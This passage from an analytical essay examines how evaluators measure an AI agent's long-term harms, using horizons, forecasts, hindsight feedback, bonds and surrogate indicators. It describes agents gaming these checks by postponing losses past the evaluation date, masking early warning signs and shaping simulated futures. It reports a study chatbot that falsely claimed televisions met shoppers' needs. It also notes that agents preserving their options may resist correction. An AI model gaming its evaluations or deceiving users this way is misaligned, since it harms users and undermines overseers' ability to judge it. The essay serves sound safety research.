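3. It respects improvements, so that a stream in which every generation is better off ranks higher.

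The condition of equal treatment makes postponing a loss pointless, because moving it from year 5 to an otherwise identical year 6 only swaps the two years.

| Rule | Ranks any two streams | Treats generations equally | Respects improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | No | Yes | No |
| Blackwell optimality | No | Except in ties | Yes |
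| Chichilnisky's criterion | Yes | No | Yes |

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings with all three properties exist. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume that a selection from infinitely many sets exists without giving a method for making it. The proof therefore provides no way to tell which of two streams such a ranking puts first.

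Zame shows that this can't be avoided. Nobody can prove that such a ranking exists from the weaker axioms that suffice for almost all of economics, or write down a formula and prove that it defines one. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2010) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Any ranking that treats generations equally and respects improvements either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description that a designer could program.

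Zame also claimed that any rule treating generations equally must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict ranking. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, a rule that treats generations equally and strictly ranks almost all pairs. They trace the mistake to one step in the proof and show that the other theorems stand. Their counterexample depends on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't give designers a usable rule.

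These theorems cover every possible infinite stream, which is more than most designers need. If an act's effects on the community always stop at some date, however late, D always settles and the undiscounted sum meets all three conditions. The impossibility matters only when the two futures can differ forever. An agent that can make them do so can exploit whichever condition the designer gave up.

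### A loss that never falls due

Suppose the loss of 60 is due in year 1, but each year the agent postpones it by another year. The community gains 15 in year 0 and matches the baseline in every later year. At each date, an evaluator can truthfully record that no loss has occurred.

If the agent can put the loss off forever at no cost, nobody is harmed under any of the rules, because a loss that never happens leaves no one worse off than under the baseline. This is strange, because putting the loss off for any fixed number of years and then stopping leaves the community 45 behind. The agent's conduct is harmless only if it never ends, which no evaluator can observe.

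Two more realistic versions give different results. In the first, the agent has a 1% chance each year of failing to postpone the loss. In the second, the agent never fails, but the community gives up 1 unit a year, starting in year 1, to keep the loss postponed. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the community's expected utility, with γ = 0.95 and φ = 20 for Chichilnisky's criterion.

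| Rule | Free and never fails | 1% chance of failure a year | Costs 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | No harm | 45 | Infinite harm |
| Overtaking | No harm | Harmful from year 29 | Harmful from year 16 |
| Long-run average | No harm | No harm | 1 a year |
| Blackwell optimality | No harm | Harmful at γ above 0.971 | Harmful at γ above 0.938 |
| Chichilnisky's criterion | No harm | No harm | 24 |

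With a 1% chance of failure each year, the loss is virtually certain to happen eventually. Because it happens only once, it doesn't change the long-run average. Chichilnisky's criterion gives it little weight, since the loss will probably come late enough for discounting to shrink it, and a loss that ends doesn't affect the long-run term.

Even before any loss occurs, the agent has exposed the community to a risk of losing 60 that it would not otherwise have faced. A clean record is weak evidence about that risk, since a 1% chance of failure each year still leaves a 61% chance of getting through fifty years without one. An evaluator has to examine what is outstanding and how the agent keeps putting it off.

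The risk is worse if the loss grows while it is postponed. At 3% a year, a loss of 60 becomes about 1,150 after a century. Each year the chance that the loss is still outstanding falls by 1% but its size rises by 3%, so the expected undiscounted loss is infinite, even though each postponement looked harmless when the agent made it.

In the version where upkeep is 1 a year, the community is worse off overall from year 16, although the loss of 60 never happens. An evaluator sees this harm only if they count the upkeep. If the community worries about the loss or can't make plans because of it, its utility should reflect that too.

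### Whether anyone can know the difference

All these rules assume that someone can at least estimate how the two futures differ. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that nobody can do this for most acts. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument. Many acts affect who will be born, often through a chain of trivial events. Those people then do things that others would not have done, with effects that keep spreading, so the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny fraction of the actual ones. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know whether an act is right. This conclusion would apply even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. Lenman takes that as a reason to reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right.

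If he is right about our ignorance, an open-ended measure of harm has a problem whether or not consequentialism is true. The figure of 45 for the 15-and-60 plan leaves out everything that happens because different people are born.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the quick replies that an act's effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond, and that its good and bad effects cancel out. The first fails because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Greaves answers the second with the mathematics of random walks. If each unforeseen effect is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. It is about 8 after 100 effects, matches the 45 after some 3,200, and reaches about 800 after a million.

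Her own reply is to compare expected consequences instead of actual ones. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out, so the difference in expected value depends only on the foreseeable effects. The expected harm of the 15-and-60 plan is then still 45.

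Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a single-coloured book from a shelf, the principle seems to give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not. But it also seems to give red one chance in however many colours there are. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some version of it must be right, since doctors and scientists rely on similar reasoning when they interpret trials. She thinks equal probabilities are clearly justified for the paired stories about the old lady, because the stories are exact counterparts. This seems right to me only in the sense that any other assignment would be arbitrary, but that is enough for the reply to work.

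The reply works for expected differences but can fail for a measure of harm. The "max" in Richens and colleagues' measure keeps possible gains from offsetting possible losses. If an act has no foreseeable effects and a million unforeseen ones of size 1, its expected benefit and expected harm are both about 400. The expected difference is 0, but an agent with λ = 10 subtracts about 4,000 for doing anything other than the default action.

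*The Paralysis Argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) makes the same point against moral theories that give reasons not to harm more weight than reasons to benefit. If nobody can expect the unforeseen effects to be mostly good, such theories imply that people should do as little as possible, which Mogensen and MacAskill regard as absurd. A designer can avoid this conclusion by averaging over the unforeseeable effects first and applying the "max" only to what remains. The designer must still keep the foreseeable effects separate for each person, or the patients a drug saves will again cancel out those it kills.

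### When the agent chooses the late effects

Greaves's reply depends on having no reason to link either act with the better future. An agent that delays a loss on purpose has such a reason. It knows that its plan leads to the loss and that doing nothing does not, so the reverse is not equally plausible. For this purpose, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable whenever the choice clearly makes it more or less likely, even if it stays very unlikely. The late loss of 60 therefore counts in full, while the plan's accidental effects still cancel in expectation.

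An evaluator who knows less than the agent may see nothing in the distant future that favours either act. But if the evaluator knows that the agent searched many plans for a good score up to year 5, the later effects no longer look evenly balanced. As with the ranking of 1,000 plans, the search favours early gains, including those that come with later losses.

Some other replies to Lenman are less effective against such an agent. *Clues for Consequentialists*, for instance, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that this is a reason to follow them.

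*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) relies on tendencies that are good evidence about ordinary choices, but an agent that searches for exceptions can find plans that fit a good pattern and still end badly.

The MIT notes mention a reply that narrows what counts as a consequence. People often treat someone else's voluntary decision as breaking a chain of causes, so most of the distant future would not count as a consequence of the original act. A measure of harm that adopted this rule would have a new loophole. An agent could install a cheap part that needs replacing every five years, knowing that the owner will neglect it, and the eventual breakdown would count as the owner's doing.

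Another, stronger reply in the notes is that a known reason keeps its force even if larger unknown ones may exist, just as one life is not worth less because other lives are also at stake. A foreseen loss of 60 is still a reason against the plan, however much else the plan might change.

In the remaining cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are serious reasons to expect better long-run effects from each option and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments that this effect is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they don't cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

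An agent can exploit such disagreement. Greaves considers representing it with a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose two credible forecasts predict the loss of 60 and a third doesn't, so the plan is worth −45, −45 or +15, while doing nothing is worth 0. On what she calls the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every forecast. The plan is permissible because it is better than doing nothing on the third forecast, and an agent that searches widely enough will often find a plan that is better on at least one forecast.

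On her restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any forecast. Doing nothing is better than the plan on two forecasts and worse on the third, so the agent has no permissible option. An agent that acted on the most pessimistic forecast, in the spirit of the committee that Bengio and colleagues describe, would reject the plan and do nothing. It would also reject a sound plan whenever one credible forecast wrongly predicted a large enough loss.

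## Substitutes for an unlimited horizon

The open-ended rules need an estimate of how two futures differ long after observation ends. Most evaluators stop at some date T and account for the later years in another way. They can value what is left at T, vary the date, judge with hindsight, penalise the agent later, rely on early signs of late outcomes, or report results for several dates.

### Putting a value on what is left

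The evaluator adds up gains and losses to T, then adds a forecast of the rest:

score = (gains minus losses up to T) + (forecast gains minus losses after T)

With the estimate that Pardo and colleagues add at each cut-off, the 15-and-60 plan scores 15 − 60q at T = 5, where q is the forecast probability of the loss in year 6. A perfect forecast has q = 1 and gives the true figure, −45. The plan passes whenever q is below 0.25, so the agent doesn't have to hide the loss completely. If the evaluator sees a one-in-five chance of the loss, the plan still scores +3.

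A forecast also requires knowing what will matter after T. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, drop that requirement. Their agent knows only a range of goals that its designers might turn out to have. At a random step t, a human reveals the true goal, and the agent pursues it from then on. They compare this with an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before any customers arrive. Until step t, the agent does best by maximising the expected value of

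Σ over i < t of γ^i × (average reward at step i) + γ^t × (average value still achievable from the state at step t)

Both averages are over the possible goals. The second term assigns a value to the state left at t, based on the agent's remaining ability to do whatever people ask of it. This gives a formal reason for penalties such as attainable utility preservation.

If the human has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary one with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Its reward at each step is (1 − p) times the average reward plus p times the average achievable value. The weight on achievable value, which favors preserving the agent's abilities, is therefore p/(1 − p) relative to the average reward, or about 0.11 when p is 10%. This weight shrinks to 0 as p does, so if the human will never reveal the goal, the agent does best by maximizing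 the average reward.

Turner and colleagues tested this score in two small grids, revealing the goal at step 10 of 20. In one, the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a pacing human. Over 1,000 random goals, an agent with the penalty beat one without it 780 times in the crate grid but only 493 times in the other, no better than chance. The researchers don't know why the results differ. Perhaps bumping into someone rules out fewer later states than pushing a crate into a corner.

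In another test, the goal penalised the side effect, and the cautious agent finished 472 points ahead with the crate and 495 ahead with the human. With the opposite goal, it finished only 2 points behind with the crate and 20 behind with the human, so it lost little by being cautious even when the designers turned out to want the reverse.

This method catches the 15-and-60 plan only if the loss reduces what the agent could still achieve. Suppose the task reward records the 15 in full, the loss is unavoidable by year 5, and a fifth of the possible goals depend on it. The loss then counts as only 12, so the plan still passes at +3. If the agent could still prevent the loss in year 5, its ability is intact and the loss doesn't count at all, even if the agent never acts to prevent it.

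The formula also measures the agent's ability, not that of the people it affects. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking to keep its options open may stop people from correcting it. Their proof assumes that the agent can't influence when the correction comes. Removing the absolute value from attainable utility preservation made no difference in these grids, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether penalising gains in ability prevents an agent from blocking correction.

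### Ending at a random date

If an agent doesn't know T, it can't aim for the year after it. Let x(t) be the person's gain or loss in year t relative to the baseline. When the evaluator draws T at random, the expected score is

Σ over T of P(T) × [x(0) + x(1) + … + x(T)] = Σ over t of P(T ≥ t) × x(t)

Year t enters the sum whenever the end date T is t or later, so its weight is the probability that T is at least t. If the comparison has a constant chance p of stopping after each year, that probability is (1 − p)^t, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − p. A 5% chance of stopping each year therefore gives the 15-and-60 plan the same break-even delay as before, 28 years.

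Other distributions produce other weights. Suppose T is equally likely to be any year from 1 to 10.

| Year of the loss | Chance that the loss counts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| 8 | 30% | 15 − 18 = −3 |
| 9 | 20% | 15 − 12 = +3 |
| 11 | 0% | +15 |

The agent can tell from the distribution alone that year 9 is late enough. An evaluator who applies the "max" at each possible end date before averaging would still record a harm of 9 for a loss in year 9, because the net loss of 45 has a 20% chance of counting. The recorded harm would be 22.5 for a loss in year 6 and 0 for a loss after year 10.

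The evaluator can cancel the discounting by dividing each year's outcome by its chance of being counted. A loss of 60 in year 9 then counts as 300 when it falls within the horizon, which brings the expected score back to −45. But four evaluations in five give +15 and the rest give −285, so a single evaluation will probably give +15.

The same variation causes trouble when a developer ranks plans. In the earlier list of 1,000 plans, ten have a loss in year 6. If the developer draws one date for the whole list, it has a 50% chance of falling before year 6, in which case the ten bad plans take the top places. Drawing a separate date for each plan is much worse, because the chance that at least one of the ten gets an early date, and so comes first, is 99.9%. A random date can deter an agent that plans for its expected score, but it doesn't protect a developer who picks the plan with the highest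 score.

An undisclosed date works similarly, except that the weights come from the agent's beliefs about T. If the evaluator keeps the date secret but always uses year 5, an agent that goes through many evaluations can learn it. The evaluator must also be willing to wait, because making the 15-and-60 plan unattractive at a delay of 50 years requires at least a quarter of all comparisons to run for 50 years or more.

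### Feedback after the consequences

Simulating outcomes can shorten the wait for evidence of harm. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They usually judge a reply before they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for raising expectations, and they collect the feedback after a simulated outcome instead.

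Their main experiment is an online shop. A chatbot can see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, but the shopper has to ask about them. The procedure has four steps:

1. A simulated shopper questions the chatbot and buys a product or declines.
2. A world model, which here is another language model, works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs.
3. An evaluator sees that outcome and compares the service with that of another chatbot.
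4. Training makes the preferred kind of service more likely.

Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The shopper's true utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and the lowest available price divided by the price paid for a suitable product. The table gives the results for a chatbot built on the small model Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
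|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that shoppers loved but that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one exchange, it claimed that two televisions had the resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did. Using even the weaker simulator removed most of the harm.

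Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two chatbots trained in these ways, built on a newer model.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an evaluator who stopped there would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. However, a television's resolution is already fixed at the time of purchase. The experiment shows the value of learning the resolution before giving feedback, but it doesn't test a loss that develops years later.

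With five years of hindsight, an evaluator approves the 15-and-60 plan, and with six rejects it. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping after N steps. When someone compares two policies, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With yearly rewards between −60 and 15 and γ = 0.95, this limit is about 1,100 after five years and falls below 10 only after 97 years. At γ = 1 there is no limit. The result is also about the discounted total, so a long enough simulation would still approve the plan when the loss is 28 years away.

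The chatbot can't use persuasive wording to improve the simulated outcome, because the simulator doesn't take the conversation as input. But it can still steer people towards choices whose bad effects the simulator leaves out. If a simulation of a mortgage ends when the customer gets the house, a chatbot that recommends unaffordable loans will get good ratings.

### Projecting how advice spreads

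Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulate the effects of a model's advice on society as well as on the user. A language model lists events that could follow from the advice, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would take days, months or years. It then identifies the groups most affected, such as small business owners, and describes their likely concerns. The model that gave the advice revises it using these descriptions. Its developers can also train it on the revised advice, so it no longer needs the simulation for each request.

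The test for indirect harm used 100 requests that seem harmless but whose answers could do damage if someone acted on them. Another language model wrote the requests and a person checked them. The method identified the harmful ones with more than 20% better accuracy than other techniques. On 100 requests from each of three existing safety tests, its replies also won 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons against replies refined by a debate between several models. When a stronger model both wrote the replies and projected the events, the figures were 99%, 61% and 50%.

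GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged these comparisons by reading the replies, and nobody tested the advice by following it. Of the mistakes Sun and colleagues examined in the projected events, 71.6% were about cause and effect and 5.4% were about timing.

They also gave the system a version of the Volkswagen case without the names and dates, in which an engineer asks for software that can recognise an emissions test. The system first offered instructions, then advised against the idea after projecting official investigations and public anger. The scandal was still in the model's training data, though, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

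This method measures its horizon in causal steps, not years. The search stops at a fixed depth or when every remaining event looks unlikely. It could find the loss of 60 in year 50 if the plan led to it directly, but miss a loss next month that lies seven steps away. An agent could therefore hide a loss behind a long chain of small events or a single unlikely one. A user can also weaken the projections by hiding a harmful request inside a long story, as Sun and colleagues found.

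Later work trains models to reason about consequences or simulates longer periods. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) reports that safety-trained models rely too much on the wording of a request, and that training on worked reasoning about outcomes made them harder to trick. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates users' working and private lives, including delayed results of their actions. In one 60-day run, it produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful than four simpler methods did. A lifelike simulation may still be wrong about what would happen to a real person.

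*ReLiveGym* (2026) avoids that problem by having agents act in replayed weeks of real events, whose outcomes are already on record. One method adds each day's settled outcomes to the agent's memory. Another starts three agents, accepts each day's decisions only from the one that has done best so far, and drops weak performers on days 2 and 7 to save money. Dropping agents this early brings back a short horizon, because an agent whose decisions turn out badly in the second week can outlast a sounder one that started slowly.

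*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people simulated futures before they approve an agent's next step. Anyone shown year 6 would refuse the 15-and-60 plan. But if the agent produces the simulations itself, it can influence which years and futures people see.

### Penalties that arrive later

An evaluator can also treat the score as provisional and update it at later reviews. A review at year 5 records the gain of 15, and another at year 10 records the loss of 60. Each review has to use the baseline from before the original act, because a baseline reset at each review can miss the loss, as the stepwise baseline does.

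The penalty then has to fall on whoever chose the plan. Deferred pay withholds the reward until later reviews are complete. Under a bond, the agent's owner deposits money in advance and loses it if harm appears. Liability makes the owner pay after harm occurs.

Suppose the owner receives the 15 from the plan and is liable for the 60, but has a 10% chance each year of going out of business. For a loss in year n, the expected payment is

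0.9ⁿ × 60

If the harm occurs in year 6, the owner's expected liability is 31.9, which is more than the gain of 15, so the owner has a reason to refuse the plan. If it occurs in year 14, the expected liability is 13.7, and the plan is profitable. Liability therefore discounts later harm by the chance that the liable party will still exist. An owner with assets of only 10 would accept the plan at any delay, because a court can't collect more than that.

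The victim must also show what caused the loss. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that late effects of AI systems are hard to trace to particular behaviours, because so much else influences people's lives. If there is a 50% chance that anyone traces the loss to the plan, the break-even delay falls from 14 years to 7. An owner can exploit this by choosing harms spread thinly over many people, or by putting the risky work in a separate company with no money.

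A bond solves the problem of the missing owner because a third party already holds the money. A bond of 60 held for 20 years fully covers the loss in year 6. However, the release date becomes the new evaluation horizon, so a loss in year 21 costs the owner nothing. Longer and larger bonds cover more harm, but they also tie up money for sound plans, and small firms may not be able to afford them.

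Deferred pay is weaker because the owner can lose only the pay. Withholding the 15 until year 10 makes the plan worth 0 to the owner, while the person still loses a net 45. An owner who sees any chance that the review will miss the loss would still go ahead.

None of these penalties can directly change a software agent that its developer has already retired, such as a model that stopped running in year 2 and gets a bad score in year 6. A penalty can still change what the developer builds next, provided that the developer bears it and knows which features of the old model to avoid.

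### Early signs of late outcomes

Evaluators can act sooner if something measurable at T predicts what happens later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements. From older records that include both the early signs and the late outcome, they estimate

index(s) = average late outcome among people whose early signs were s

Researchers then calculate the index for people in a new experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. In a Californian job-training programme, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

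The method requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the early signs. The relationship in the old records must also still hold, and it may not once someone has a reason to hide those signs. Suppose the loss in the 15-and-60 plan is a building's partial collapse, and in the past 90% of buildings with visible cracks in year 5 partly collapsed in year 6. The index predicts a loss of 54 from the cracks, so the plan scores −39. If the agent spends 1 on plaster to cover the cracks, the index predicts no loss and the plan scores +14.

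The shop experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. Satisfaction at the end of a conversation is an early sign of whether a purchase will work out. Liang and colleagues found that this satisfaction rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not significantly among those who used the chatbot trained to raise the rating (p = 0.47).

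The same thing happened on a much larger scale with recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms first optimised for clicks and views, then saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Many switched to long-term retention as a sign of satisfaction. But people may also keep returning because they are addicted, and switching to this longer-term measure often failed to reduce such harms or made them worse.

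*Position* sets out several options for chatbots that give personal advice. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty, once researchers have checked that these features predict real outcomes. A harder option is to use a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to follow up with people days or weeks later and compare whole conversations by how much regret they led to.

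Follow-up makes it safer to use predictions. In potential-based shaping, the agent receives a bonus at each step for the change in predicted value, γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction). Over a whole conversation, these bonuses cancel, apart from the starting prediction and a final one that the designer sets to 0. An inaccurate prediction may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behaviour scores best. This works only if the reward also includes the real late outcome. If the designer stops at T and keeps the last prediction in the score, the agent can again raise its score by inflating that prediction.

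### Several dates and what they leave behind

An evaluator who can't justify a single T can report the result for several values of T. The report should also list anything left at each of those dates that could cause later gains or losses, such as debts, wear or, in the school-closure example, people still susceptible to infection.

| Date | Net gain so far | Left behind |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | +15 | A loss of 60 due in year 6 |
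| T = 5 | +15 | A loss of 60 due in year 6 |
| T = 6 | −45 | Nothing |
| T = 10 | −45 | Nothing |

The sign changes between years 5 and 6, so the verdict depends on the evaluation date. Readers can see this from the last column at T = 1, without a forecast of when other people will discover the loss.

This works as long as nobody has to reduce the table to one number. If someone averages the results for years 1 to 10, the weights are the same as with a random end date, and a loss in year 9 again passes as harmless. Taking the worst date would catch any loss within the range, but it would also count the painful life-saving treatment as a harm of 15, because the patient is worse off on the first day.

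The list of what remains at the horizon can be more informative than the dates. If an act today causes a loss in year 30, some trace of the cause must exist in year 5, and a complete description of year 5 would include it. But no real list is complete, and an agent that has to report debts but not worn machinery can save money by skipping maintenance. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which using AI first raised their productivity, then gradually eroded their expertise. An evaluator who recorded only output would have missed the erosion while it was happening, but regular tests of unaided skill could have shown it.

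Silva and colleagues similarly want epidemic models to report gaps in education, lost income and mental health as well as cases and deaths. They also recommend consulting teachers, social scientists and affected families about what to include. These people may think of losses an evaluator has missed, and the agent has less control over the list of losses if others help write it.

### Combining the methods

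Several of these methods compensate for each other's faults. A random end date gives too little weight to late losses, and a forecast may miss them. Suppose T is again equally likely to be any year from 1 to 10, the loss falls in year 9, and the evaluator adds a forecast whenever the comparison ends early. The loss counts in full 20% of the time and with the forecast's probability q the other 80%, so its expected size is

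60 × (0.2 + 0.8q)

This exceeds the gain of 15 whenever q is above about 6%, compared with 25% for the forecast alone. A list of debts and other remaining causes would improve the forecast, and a bond held beyond year 10 could pay for some of the losses the forecast misses. Tracking real outcomes can then correct the forecasts and early signs used in later decisions.

A bond works badly with a random horizon because the bond's owner needs to know its release date, which reveals the evaluation date that the random horizon was supposed to hide. The evaluator can randomise the release date too, but only up to the longest period for which owners will leave their money on deposit.

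Every combination still depends on a prediction of what happens after the last real observation, or leaves those years out. As in the ranking of 1,000 plans, a search favours the plans that the prediction gets wrong. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured how accurate such predictions remain as an agent learns. One model proposed ways to improve other models, and a second predicted how well the proposals would work. To check the predictions, the researchers carried out four proposals in each of 60 test cases. Early in training, a fixed predictor did about as well as one the researchers kept updating, but the fixed one became less reliable as the proposer changed.

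Updating the predictor requires real outcomes, which the researchers could get by running the proposals. If a plan causes a loss in year 30, an evaluator would have to wait 30 years for the first correction, and the agent could keep choosing plans with the same flaw until then.
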